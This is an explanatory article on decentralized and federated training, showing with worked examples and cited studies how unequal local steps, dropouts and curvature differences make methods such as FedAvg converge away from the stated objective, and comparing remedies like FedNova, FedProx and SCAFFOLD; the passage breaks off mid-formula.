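# Decentralized and federated training: how differing nodes can drift from a shared objective

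## Decentralized training and what drift from a shared objective means

In decentralized training, many machines with different owners train a single machine-learning model. Each machine or cluster, called a node, works on its own copy or part of the model and exchanges updates with the others, usually over ordinary internet links. In federated learning, the older branch of the field, the nodes also hold data that never leave them, such as the messages on a phone or a hospital's patient records. Nodes differ in their data, speed, hardware and interests, so the model they produce together can come to serve a different objective from the one the organisers announced. A gap between the two objectives that lasts or grows is called drift.

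A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Its loss measures its errors on some body of data. For example, a language model has a high loss if it gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Training consists of many steps, each of which computes the gradient on a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. A local step is one that a node takes on its own before it exchanges anything, and a round is a full cycle of local steps, exchange and combination.

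### Four ways to train one model

One owner usually trains a large model in one data centre. As Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora*, all copies of the model must hold the same parameters before every step. The processors then exchange gradients and apply the same update, so the copies cannot diverge. However, one slow or broken processor holds up all the others. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 processors, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A single owner can tolerate such interruptions because it can replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy.

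Federated learning trains models on data that cannot or should not be moved. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for models that learn from data on mobile phones. The field has since widened, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms. One uses up to ten billion phones and other small devices, and its designers expect 5 percent or more of the devices in any round to drop out. The other links between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always online. In both forms, a server coordinates the training but never receives the raw data.

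Training over the internet by vetted nodes addresses a different problem, which is that computing power is scattered. The data are often public, and the organisers can distribute them however they choose. Only approved participants may join. INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, was trained this way. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own run on a permissionless paid network, where nodes could join and leave without approval. A blockchain protocol handled the nodes' rewards, and a validator (a participant that scores the others' contributions) chose whose updates would enter the model in each round.

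A training run that anyone can join can still have central control. In the Agora run, a central gatekeeper checked each newcomer's software and assigned the newcomer a part of the model to work on. Avent and colleagues note that even in networks with no server, where nodes exchange updates directly with their neighbours, a central authority may still choose the model, the algorithm and its settings. A person or a vote has to set the shared objective before nodes can drift from it.

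### The stated objective and its weights

The objective usually takes the form of a weighted average. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, write it as

F(x) = p₁F₁(x) + p₂F₂(x) + … + pₘFₘ(x), or in short F(x) = Σ pᵢFᵢ(x).

Here x is the model, Fᵢ(x) is its average loss on the data of node i, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. The standard pᵢ is node i's share of all the examples, so a node with 600 examples out of 1,000 has a weight of 0.6. F is the stated objective, the function that the organisers claim to be minimising.

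Weighting by data volume isn't neutral. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) ask, "Which expected loss is federated learning seeking to minimize?" They imagine a training run that reaches mostly expensive phones, 70 percent of whose users are software engineers or other technical people. On the phones that most of the public carries, technical people make up 5 percent of users. The model will fit the technical users even though the algorithm follows the formula exactly.

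Their proof that the choice matters uses two nodes and a model that predicts one label. Every example on node A has the label 1. On node B, half the labels are 0 and half are 1, and the inputs don't distinguish any of the examples. If the two nodes have equal weight, the optimal model gives label 1 a probability of three quarters, with a loss of about 0.29 on A and 0.84 on B. If the organisers instead minimise the higher of the two losses, the optimal probability is one half, and both nodes have a loss of 0.69. More data would not bring the two answers together, since each is already exact for its own objective. Choosing between them requires a decision about how much each node's data should count, which optimisation can't settle.

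Sometimes the organisers do not know how they would want to weight the nodes. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) treats the true mixture of the nodes' data as unknown. The weights in effect during a given night's rounds can also differ from the stated ones, because phones typically take part only while they are charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. McMahan and colleagues remark that speakers of American and British English will probably plug theirs in at different hours.

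### Federated averaging, step by step

Many methods for training outside a single data centre descend from federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks some of the nodes at random and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each node trains that model on its own data for a number of local steps.
3. Each node returns the result. It can send the whole new model or only the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with; the arithmetic comes out the same. Engineers call this difference a pseudo-gradient, because the server can use it where it would otherwise use a gradient.
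4. The server takes the weighted average of the differences, adds it to the current model, and begins the next round.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0. Three nodes with 600, 300 and 100 examples finish their local training at 2.5, 1.8 and 3.0. Their changes from 2.0 are +0.5, −0.2 and +1.0, and their weights, which are their shares of the examples, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average change is 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.34, so the next round starts from 2.34.

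McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks produces a useful model. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, so it resets all the nodes to the same parameters at the start of every round.

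If every node takes exactly one step, using all its data, the weighted average of the nodes' gradients equals the gradient of F, so the combined update is the same step that one machine holding all the data would have taken. This no longer holds from the second local step onwards, because each node then computes its gradient at its own, already changed, model. A node with unusual data moves towards the parameters that fit those data best. Researchers call this movement towards a local optimum between two exchanges "client drift". It is one cause of drift in the general sense, which is a broader term.

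### Why nodes exchange so seldom

Slow links rule out the obvious remedy for drift, which is to exchange updates after every step and so keep the mathematics simple. Processors in a data centre communicate at hundreds of gigabits per second, while home and office connections run at hundreds of megabits. For a model with billions of parameters, Avraham and colleagues estimate that one full exchange over a residential connection takes tens of minutes, while a step in a data centre takes less than a second. McMahan and colleagues faced the same imbalance with phones, which they expected to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and concluded that the burden of computation was negligible compared with that of communication.

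To communicate less often, nodes take more training steps between exchanges. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on posts from more than 500,000 authors, treating each author as a node. The model needed 820 rounds to reach a given accuracy when nodes took one step per round, and 35 when they took many.

*DiLoCo* (2023), short for distributed low-communication training, applied the same idea to large language models, with several hundred local steps between exchanges. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) explains that each exchange requires as much communication as it would in ordinary training, but exchanges happen only once every hundred steps or so.

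The timings in *Covenant-72B* show how much computing time nodes save by exchanging updates less often. Nodes computed for 20 minutes, completing 30 local steps of about 40 seconds each, and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing about 94 percent of the time. If they had paused for the same 70 seconds after every step, they would have been computing only a little more than a third of the time. The 70-second exchange was already shortened by the organisers' compression of the updates by a factor of more than 146.

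Nodes spend less time waiting when they synchronise less often, but Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that the nodes' copies of the model diverge further the more local steps they take before averaging. The average then less closely resembles the update that tightly synchronised training would have made. In DiLoCo, the final loss gets worse as the number of nodes or local steps increases. This does not necessarily mean that the model has drifted from the shared objective. The nodes in such a run usually train on slices of one dataset, with next-word prediction as their common task, so a higher final loss may only mean that the model has made less progress on the intended function. Unequal weights can change the target only if the nodes' own losses also differ. If every Fᵢ were the same function, any weighted average of them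 would be that function too.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A finished model can differ from what was announced in three ways, each with its own causes and remedies. A restaurant chain can illustrate all three. It asks the cooks at its branches to improve a common soup recipe, averages their changes every week, and promises that each branch will count equally.

An aggregation gap occurs when the combined updates minimise something other than the shared objective F. Wang and colleagues proved that FedAvg has this defect when nodes take unequal numbers of local steps. It then settles on a surrogate objective that gives more weight to the nodes that take more steps, although nobody chose that weighting. Step counts can differ without bad faith, because one node may have a larger dataset, another a faster chip, and a third other work running in the background.

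Now the chain starts to pay a bonus for every change a cook submits. Cooks send in many trivial changes, and some copy their neighbours'. This is the payment gap, where nodes are rewarded for something other than lowering F. Permissionless networks pay by a contribution score, so nodes have a reason to do whatever raises the score, whether or not it is useful. Lidin and colleagues built in a filter against submissions that looked copied, which suggests they expected the score to misjudge useful work at times. A payment gap becomes drift when the updates that pay best also push the parameters somewhere that minimising F would not. A copied update may instead waste the organisers' money without affecting the training.

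The third gap, the goal gap, is the difference between F, a training loss, and what the organisers said they wanted. Suppose the chain has promised its customers healthier food but judges the recipe by how much soup they leave in the bowl. Adding salt makes customers leave less, so the recipe scores better without being healthier, even though the cooks work equally hard and nobody cheats. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) gives a formal version, in which an organiser wants a model for its own kind of data but has only a small sample of it. Minimising the combined loss of the other nodes does not in general minimise the loss on the organiser's data.

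*Covenant-72B* describes a more familiar case. The network trained its model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 1.1 trillion tokens of mostly web text. A low prediction loss was not enough to make the model fit for conversation, so Lidin and colleagues trained it further on data that included conversations and instructions.

The goal gap occurs in machine learning generally, so when a decentralized model disappoints its organisers in this way, decentralization is not the cause. LLaMA-2-70B and K2, two models from conventional data centres with which Lidin and colleagues compare theirs, also have separate chat versions produced by further training. The aggregation gap does not strictly require many owners either. A company that links its own distant data centres and lets each take hundreds of local steps can also have it if the sites hold different data and work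 at different speeds. Only the payment gap depends on participants with interests of their own.

Attributing a failure to decentralization requires comparing the run with one in a single data centre that uses the same data and loss. Avraham and colleagues made this comparison for their 8.6-billion-parameter model and found that the training loss of the open run stayed close to that of the centralized one. This is good evidence against a large aggregation gap in that run, but it is not evidence about the goal gap, since both losses could fall together while neither model came closer to what its organisers had promised.

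## Proofs that unequal work changes the objective

Wang and colleagues worked out exactly where FedAvg converges when nodes take different numbers of local steps. In their central case, which is simple enough to check by hand, every node is honest, computes exact gradients and participates in every round, but the model still converges to a point other than the minimum of F.

### Two honest nodes

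Suppose the model has a single parameter, x. The data of node A fit best at x = 0 and those of node B at x = 10. Each node's loss is half the squared distance from its own optimum eᵢ:

Fᵢ(x) = ½(x − eᵢ)².

The organisers have promised both nodes equal weight, so F is the plain average of the two losses and has its minimum at x = 5. Node A has the faster chip, so it takes 30 local steps per round while node B takes 10.

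The gradient of Fᵢ is x − eᵢ, which is simply the distance still to go. A local step subtracts η times the gradient, where η (eta) is the step size, so each step leaves the node at 1 − η times its previous distance from eᵢ. After τᵢ steps (tau, the number of local steps node i takes in a round), the distance has shrunk to (1 − η)^τᵢ of what it was. The node has therefore covered this fraction of the way from the shared model to its own optimum:

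1 − (1 − η)^τᵢ.

With η = 0.05, node A moves 78.5 percent of the way to 0 in each round, and node B moves 40.1 percent of the way to 10. If the shared model starts at 5, the correct answer, A returns a change of −3.93 and B returns a change of +2.01. The average is −0.96, so the server moves the model from 5 to 4.04. The model keeps moving towards 0 in later rounds until the two changes cancel at x = 3.38, where 0.785x = 0.401(10 − x).

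For any number of nodes with equal promised weights, the same reasoning gives the resting point as

Σ [1 − (1 − η)^τᵢ] eᵢ / Σ [1 − (1 − η)^τᵢ].

Smaller steps make the gap larger. When η is tiny, a node has hardly moved by its last step, so all its steps are about equally long and the fraction it covers is close to ητᵢ. The η then cancels, leaving

Σ τᵢeᵢ / Σ τᵢ,

which in the example is (30 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 40 = 2.5. This is the result that Wang and colleagues state as a lemma, assuming a sufficiently small step size, exact gradients and full attendance. The point 2.5 is the exact minimum of a surrogate objective in which A has a weight of three quarters and B one quarter.

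With large steps, both nodes nearly reach their own optima before they report back, so A's extra steps add little. At η = 0.2 the model settles at 4.72. Engineers commonly shrink the step size towards the end of a run to help the model settle, but here that would move it further from 5. Extra rounds don't help, because the model has already converged. The error also has no upper bound. If B's optimum were at 1,000, the model would tend to 250 instead of 500 as the step size shrinks.

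### The weights that FedAvg really uses

The promised weights pᵢ need not be equal. Wang and colleagues show that for small steps the weight node i has in effect is

wᵢ = pᵢτᵢ / Σ pⱼτⱼ.

This matters for FedAvg as McMahan and colleagues first described it, because each node passes over its own data a fixed number of times. A node with twice the data then takes twice as many steps. Since pᵢ and τᵢ both grow in proportion to a node's data, its effective weight grows with the square of its data. For example, three nodes with 600, 300 and 100 examples have intended weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If each makes one pass in batches of ten, they take 60, 30 and 10 steps, and their effective weights become 78, 20 and 2 percent, so the smallest node loses nearly four fifths of its influence.

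Nodes that take the same number of steps can still have unequal weight if they run different optimisers. Momentum, a common technique, adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Under the general formula in the same work, ten steps with a momentum of 0.9 count for as much as 41 plain steps of the same size. A node that uses momentum would therefore have about four times the weight of a node that takes ten plain steps. Differing schedules for shrinking the step size also shift the weights.

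Some systems don't train in rounds. *CoASFL* (2026) examines one in which nodes compute the lower layers of a network and a server updates the upper layers each time a node's results arrive, so faster nodes trigger more updates. In a test with 20 nodes, when the nodes had similar data, this imbalance mainly changed how much each one contributed, but when their data differed, it also skewed the updates towards the frequent contributors, slowed convergence and lowered the final accuracy.

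### Three remedies and their price

The organisers can require every node to take the same number of steps. In the two-node example this puts the model at exactly 5, whatever the step size, but A is then idle for two thirds of every round while B finishes. This exact result depends on the two losses having the same curvature. If their curvatures differ, some bias can remain even with equal step counts.

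FedProx, an earlier method, adds a penalty to each node's loss that grows with the squared distance from the shared model. The penalty has an adjustable strength, μ (mu), and it has a stronger effect on nodes that take many steps than on those that take few. In the example, with μ = 1 and η = 0.05, the resting point moves from 3.38 to 4.05, but each round closes only 40 percent of the remaining distance to that point, compared with 59 percent under FedAvg. Wang and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. As the product ημ rises towards 1, the effective weights approach the intended ones, but the benefit of taking many local steps disappears because a node's whole round of work counts for no more than a single step.

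FedNova (federated normalized averaging) lets every node work at full speed. The server divides each node's update by the number of local steps the node took, averages the results using the weights set by the shared objective, and multiplies by the average step count so that training doesn't slow down. If nodes use momentum or a penalty, the server divides by the corresponding effective step count instead.

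FedNova removes the gap completely only in the limit of small steps. These are the resting points in the two-node example, where the stated optimum is 5:

| Step size η | FedAvg | FedNova |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.72 | 7.28 |
| 0.05 | 3.38 | 6.05 |
| 0.01 | 2.69 | 5.24 |
| towards 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

FedNova divides by the step count, which treats 30 steps as three times as much progress as 10. But each step is shorter than the one before, so at η = 0.05, A's 30 steps take it less than twice as far as 10 would. FedNova therefore discounts A too heavily, and the model lands on B's side of 5. At η = 0.2, FedNova's model ends up further from 5 than FedAvg's. This doesn't contradict FedNova's convergence proof, which assumes a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows and so doesn't cover runs with a fixed step size.

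### The tests of 2020 and 2021

Wang and colleagues checked their lemma in a simulation with 30 nodes, each with a quadratic loss like those above. They started with a step size of 0.05 and divided it by five after 600 rounds and again after 900. When every node took 30 steps, FedAvg and FedNova were the same algorithm. When the step counts ranged from 1 to 96 with a mean of 30, FedAvg stopped short of the true minimum, FedProx got slightly closer but more slowly, and FedNova did far better than both.

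In a third version, each node drew a new random step count every round. FedAvg again kept a gap. Since no node was faster on average, the gap looks more like noise from weights that change every round than a consistent bias toward particular nodes. VRLSGD, which corrects local gradients but assumes equal step counts, diverged.

The main neural network test of FedNova used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. Sixteen nodes held very uneven shares of the training pictures, differing in both the amount of data and the mix of classes. With two passes over its local data, a node took from 16 to 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, accuracy on the undivided test set was 66.3 percent with FedNova and 60.7 percent without it when nodes used plain gradient descent, and 73.3 percent against 65.3 percent when they used momentum. When nodes made a random two to five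 passes each round, FedNova's gain with plain gradient descent was 9 points.

These gains are large for a change of weights, but they don't measure the aggregation gap directly, because accuracy after 100 rounds depends on how fast training converges as well as where. In the comparison with FedProx, FedNova gained about 10 points, but it also restored the step length that FedProx's penalty had cut, so the weights don't explain the whole gain. With SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects every local step for the difference between the node's gradient and the average one, accuracy was 74.7 percent under either set of weights. This is plausible, because the correction makes the nodes move in roughly the same direction, and their average is then nearly the same under any weights. However, SCAFFOLD doubles the amount of communication.

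An independent benchmark, *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021), soon reported less favourable results. It compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on nine datasets, usually with ten nodes that all took part in every round. When the nodes held very different amounts of data but the same mix of classes, the imbalance had little effect on FedAvg's accuracy, and FedNova was not the best method on any dataset. On a forest-cover dataset, FedAvg reached 88.1 percent accuracy and FedNova 51.2 percent.

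FedAvg's good results in that setting agree with the theory, since reweighting nearly identical losses hardly changes the target. Reweighting therefore doesn't explain FedNova's poor results, which may come from the size of its server updates. Suppose one node holds 55 percent of the data and nine others hold 5 percent each, and all make the same number of passes. The multipliers that FedNova applies to the raw updates then add up to 3.25, whereas FedAvg's add up to 1. If every node has trained almost to its own optimum, the server far overshoots the average of those optima. This may well have happened in the benchmark, where the nodes made ten passes per round.

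### Nodes whose updates do not arrive

Attendance changes the weights too. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, extended the quadratic case to unreliable connections. Their server picks nodes at random with equal probability, and the upload from node i fails with probability qᵢ. For small steps, the model then tends on average to

Σ (1 − qᵢ)τᵢeᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)τᵢ.

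Suppose A takes 30 steps and all its uploads arrive, while B takes 10 steps and half its uploads fail. Their weights are then in the ratio 30 to 5, and the model tends to 1.43 instead of 5. The two biases can also cancel, so unequal speed alone does not prove that the result is biased. If A loses 70 percent of its uploads and B loses 10 percent, both have an effective count of 9 steps, and the model tends to 5.

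Fixing only one of the causes leaves the other in place. When B fails half the time, FedNova corrects for the step counts but not for B's failures, and brings the model to 3.33 in the small-step limit. Scaling up B's updates to make up for the lost ones, without correcting for step counts, brings it to 2.5.

Weng and colleagues propose to correct both through the choice of nodes. Their method, FedACS, picks node i with a probability proportional to

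pᵢ / [(1 − qᵢ)τᵢ],

so the server calls on slow and unreliable nodes more often. B would have to receive six picks for every one that A receives. The price is that the fast, reliable machine spends most rounds unused. With equal picks, an average of 17.5 local steps per pick reach the server, and with FedACS only 8.6. The server must also know every node's failure rate and step count before it chooses, and a wrong estimate brings some of the bias back.

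One simulation used 30 nodes with ten-parameter quadratic losses and drew 15 picks per round. Step counts ranged from 1 to 30 and failure rates from 1 to 30 percent. FedAvg could settle far from the true minimum. In another simulation with 20 nodes, FedACS ended closer to the minimum than FedAvg, FedNova and the other methods tested. Its distance from the minimum depended mainly on the step size and the number of parameters.

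Their image tests are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, FedACS needed 100 rounds to reach 40 percent accuracy, FedAvg 143 and FedNova 161, so correcting for step counts alone was slower than no correction. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance in FedNova when uploads fail. But a method that picks nodes by the size of their gradients and ignores speed and reliability needed only 80 rounds. Models reach 40 percent early in training on this dataset, so the number of rounds it takes is weak evidence of where a method finally converges.

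The formula for the resting point assumes that failure rates stay constant. If they change from round to round, so does the surrogate objective, and the model may never settle. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It first shows the familiar bias with two nodes whose optima are 0 and 100, where FedAvg ends far from 50 under most combinations of attendance rates. *FedeRage* (2026) reports the same pattern with five nodes, three of which attended with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. The model fitted the regular participants but performed poorly for the rare ones.

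Xiang and colleagues then let attendance rise and fall over time. They trained 100 nodes on photographs of house numbers and gave all the nodes the same attendance probability,

p[γ sin(0.1πt) + (1 − γ)],

where t is the round and γ (gamma) sets the size of the swings. With p = 0.1, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered FedAvg's accuracy by more than 10 percent, which they present as the effect of changing attendance. However, the average of this expression is p(1 − γ), so mean attendance also fell, from 9 to 5 percent. Some of the loss may simply be due to less training. And as all the nodes followed the same schedule, none of them gained a lasting advantage in weight.

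Most earlier remedies need participation rates that the server knows, that stay constant, or that even out over a fixed number of rounds. Others have the server store the last update from every node, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Xiang and colleagues propose FedSWE, which needs neither advance knowledge of participation nor stored updates. A returning node enlarges its update to make up for the rounds it missed, and the server smooths the shared model over time. They prove that the shared model approaches a stationary point of F (a point where the gradient is zero), provided that nodes come and go independently of one another. A power cut that takes a whole region offline would break this condition. FedSWE still helped in their experiments when participation was correlated, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

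### What the proofs leave open for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is non-convex, so it can have many minima, unlike the quadratic case. For such losses, Wang and colleagues prove the weaker result that FedAvg approaches a stationary point of the surrogate objective Σ wᵢFᵢ. They assume that the losses are smooth, that each node's gradient estimate is correct on average and has limited noise, and that the nodes' gradients differ from one another by a limited amount.

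For F itself, they prove a limit on how large the remaining gradient can be. With enough rounds, the smallest squared gradient of F seen during training is at most 2χ²κ². Here κ² (kappa squared) measures how much the nodes' gradients disagree, and

χ² = Σ (pᵢ − wᵢ)² / wᵢ

measures the mismatch between promised and effective weights. Weng and colleagues later obtained a limit half as large for the average over all rounds, and their version includes failed uploads.

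The two-node example shows that the error can be as large as this remainder. With promised weights of ½ and ½ and effective weights of ¾ and ¼, χ² is one third. The disagreement κ² is 18.75, so the product is 6.25. At the resting point of 2.5, the gradient of F is −2.5, and its square is also 6.25. Wang and colleagues use two nodes of this kind to prove that the error is not an artefact of their method. But the losses in this example are quadratic and were chosen for the purpose. For a given neural network, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, and the actual gradient could be much smaller.

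The error disappears if κ² is zero. Wang and colleagues associate this with nodes whose losses are identical, but under their formula κ² can also be zero when the losses differ but share their stationary points. A network large enough to fit every node's data at once could come close to this, because parameters that minimise every Fᵢ also minimise any weighted average of them. No such parameters exist when nodes need different answers to the same input, as with Mohri and colleagues' two nodes, whose indistinguishable examples carried different mixes of labels.

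A small gradient is also weak evidence that the model is good. F can have good and bad stationary points, and the proofs don't determine which one a run will reach. Different weights early in training might lead the model to a different stationary point, with a higher or lower loss. For the same reason, the formula can't predict how much a given imbalance in speed will change accuracy.

The analysis is also limited to optimisers for which a node's total change is a fixed weighted sum of its gradients, such as plain gradient descent and momentum. Adam, a standard choice for language models, rescales each parameter's step based on the gradients so far. Wang and colleagues left adaptive methods to future work, so their weights pᵢτᵢ / Σ pⱼτⱼ are at best an approximation for a language model trained with Adam.

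## Proofs about how small errors add up over rounds

Even when every node takes the same number of steps, FedAvg can settle away from the minimum of F if the nodes' losses differ in curvature, which is how fast the gradient grows with distance from the optimum. A single round may add only a small error, but how much that error matters after thousands of rounds depends on whether later rounds cancel it, hold it at a fixed size or add to it.

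### Client drift with equal step counts

Suppose node A's data again fit best at x = 0 and node B's at x = 10, and the organisers have promised to weight the two nodes equally. This time A's loss has curvature 1 and B's has curvature 4, so their gradients are x and 4(x − 10). These cancel at x = 8, the minimum of F, which is closer to B's optimum because B's loss rises faster.

Both nodes start a round at 8 with a step size of 0.1. In the first local step, A's gradient is 8 and B's is −8, so A moves to 7.2, B moves to 8.8, and their average is still 8. A's second step is −0.72, but B's is only +0.48, because B has already moved 40 percent of the way to its own optimum and its gradient has shrunk by 40 percent. From then on, A's steps are larger than B's. After ten steps, A has moved by −5.21 and B by +1.99, and averaging the two takes the server's model from 8 to 6.39.

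In later rounds the model settles at 6.04, where the two nodes' changes cancel. With one local step per round it would settle at 8, and with fifty at 5.01. After fifty steps both nodes have nearly reached their own optima, 0 and 10, so the server is averaging those optima rather than minimising the average loss.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, derived a formula for this bias. For a model with one parameter and K local steps of a small size η, the distance from the true optimum is approximately

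½η(K − 1) × the average over nodes of gᵢ(hᵢ − h)/h.

Here gᵢ and hᵢ are the gradient and curvature of node i's loss at the true optimum, and h is the average curvature. In the example the average is −4.8, so ten steps of size 0.01 should bring the model to 7.78, which matches the exact calculation. The bias disappears with a single local step. It also disappears if all the curvatures are equal, as they were for the earlier pair of nodes, however far apart the nodes' optima are.

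### What a smaller step size can fix

Running more rounds does not remove the bias if the step size stays fixed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* with a linear regression problem in which every node computes exact gradients and takes part in every round. With K > 1 local steps and any small fixed step size η, FedAvg's final distance from the optimum is at least a constant multiple of η(K − 1).

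They also proved that a shrinking step size removes the gap. Their schedule reduces it roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the local steps so far. The proof covers losses that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature everywhere. The price is speed, as the two-node example shows for ten local steps per round:

| Step size η | Resting point (the optimum is 8) | Share of the remaining distance closed per round |
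|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.04 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 7.78 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 7.98 | 2.5% |

A smaller step size is a remedy only for this kind of drift, since with unequal step counts it can make the bias larger.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) prove that drift limits how fast FedAvg can converge. For some strongly convex losses, its error after R rounds falls no faster than 1/R², even with exact gradients and every node participating in every round. Halving the distance to the optimum then takes about twice as many rounds. Ordinary gradient descent on such losses needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each halving.

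Mangold and colleagues suggest using Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a classical technique, to reduce the bias without taking tiny steps. The bias is nearly proportional to the step size, so one can estimate the result for a step size approaching zero from two runs with different step sizes. In the example, ten steps of size 0.01 lead to 7.780 and ten of size 0.005 lead to 7.891. Doubling the second result and subtracting the first gives 8.002. The nodes need no extra memory, but they have to train twice. The proof requires strong convexity, and two runs of a neural network may end in different minima, in which case extrapolating between them would make little sense.

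### SCAFFOLD, step by step

To correct its local steps, each node in SCAFFOLD stores a control variate, cᵢ, which estimates the node's own gradient near the shared model. The server stores c, the average of the nodes' control variates. All of these can start at zero.

1. The server sends the model x and the average control variate c to the nodes taking part.
2. In each local step, node i computes its gradient as usual, subtracts cᵢ and adds c. It uses the result in place of its own gradient.
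3. After its last step, the node sets cᵢ to the average of the gradients it computed in this round. Alternatively, it can make an extra pass over its data to compute the gradient at the model it received, which costs more but can be more stable.
4. The node returns the change in its model and the change in cᵢ, and the server uses them to update x and c.

At the true optimum of 8, A's control variate should be 8 and B's −8, with an average of zero. A's corrected gradient is 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, and B's is also zero, so neither node moves, however many local steps it takes. If the organisers switched to SCAFFOLD when FedAvg had settled at 6.04, with all the control variates at zero, the model would still be at 6.04 after the first round, because the nodes would not have measured their gradients until that round. It would reach 6.83 after two rounds, 7.73 after four and 7.99 after eight.

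SCAFFOLD doubles the communication and also takes up memory. Between rounds, each node must store a control variate as large as the model, which is 144 gigabytes for a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each. A phone that takes part only once gets little benefit, since its control variate is still zero when it starts. Wang and colleagues also point out that SCAFFOLD was designed for nodes that take equal numbers of steps.

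Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD by training a simple linear classifier on handwritten characters to 50 percent accuracy, with 20 of 100 nodes taking part in each round. When they sorted the data by class, so the nodes had little in common, FedAvg needed 258 rounds with one pass over the local data per round and 711 with ten passes. SCAFFOLD needed 77 and 286. A method that took one step per round needed 317, so SCAFFOLD lost most of its advantage over that method at ten passes. When a tenth of each node's data was a random sample of the whole, FedAvg needed only 25 rounds at ten passes and SCAFFOLD needed 16. This small overlap between the nodes helped FedAvg far more than SCAFFOLD's correction had. In a test with a small neural network and sorted data, the best accuracy within 1,000 rounds was 80.1 percent for SCAFFOLD and 78.7 percent for FedAvg.

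The theory gives a reason for the weaker results with many passes. A control variate describes the gradient at the start of a round and goes out of date as the node moves. This happens faster when the node's curvature is further from the average. For quadratic losses, the theory gives a rule of thumb that the useful number of local steps is the largest curvature divided by this difference. In the two-node example, that is 4/1.5, or about three, and further steps would mostly waste computing time.

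SCAFFOLD also leaves a small bias when nodes estimate their gradients from random batches, as they nearly always do. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) shows that this bias doesn't shrink as more nodes join, although the model's random scatter around its average position does, up to a limit. The bias arises because a loss can be steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. Noise moves the model to both sides equally, but the steeper side pushes it back harder, so it spends more time on the flatter side. The effect is absent when the loss is quadratic. Training on one machine with a fixed step size produces the same kind of bias, so finding it in a shared model isn't evidence that the nodes conflict.

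### When errors cancel, settle or grow

In the two-node example, a round of ten local steps moves the model by −1.61 if it starts at the optimum of 8. Each round also preserves 17.7 percent of any existing deviation. Over many rounds, the deviation therefore approaches −1.61 / (1 − 0.177) = −1.96, which puts the model at 6.04.

The same arithmetic works for other sources of error. The following toy model is an illustration and not a result about any real network:

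deviation next round = r × deviation now + b.

Here b is the new error added in each round, which could come from client drift, compression or a rounding difference between two kinds of chip. The fraction of the old deviation that remains after a round is r. For one step of size η on a loss with curvature h, r equals 1 − ηh, which is below 1 where the loss curves upwards and exactly 1 where it is flat.

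Suppose each round adds an error of b = 0.01. If a fraction r = 0.99 of the existing deviation carries over each round, the deviation levels off at 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, because at that size each round removes as much as it adds. If r = 1, nothing is removed, and the deviation reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds. If r = 1 but each error is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical deviation after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

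| r | Deviation after 10,000 rounds, constant error of 0.01 | Typical deviation, random error of ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

A small consistent error can therefore do more damage than a large random one. The error's direction also matters, because training corrects only errors that affect the loss. Suppose a model makes its predictions from the sum of two parameters, u + v. If an error raises the sum, the loss rises and the next gradient pushes the sum back. If an error raises u and lowers v by the same amount, the predictions and the loss stay the same, so no gradient opposes the change. Repeated over the whole run, such errors can move u a long way. This does no harm as long as only the sum matters, but it can cause problems if the organisers later use the model for a task that depends on u alone.

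Deviations can also grow faster than in a straight line. *FedPD* proves this with a pair of nodes whose losses are ½x² and −½x². *FedPD* (2020) gives the multiplier for a round of K local steps as

½[(1 + η)ᴷ + (1 − η)ᴷ],

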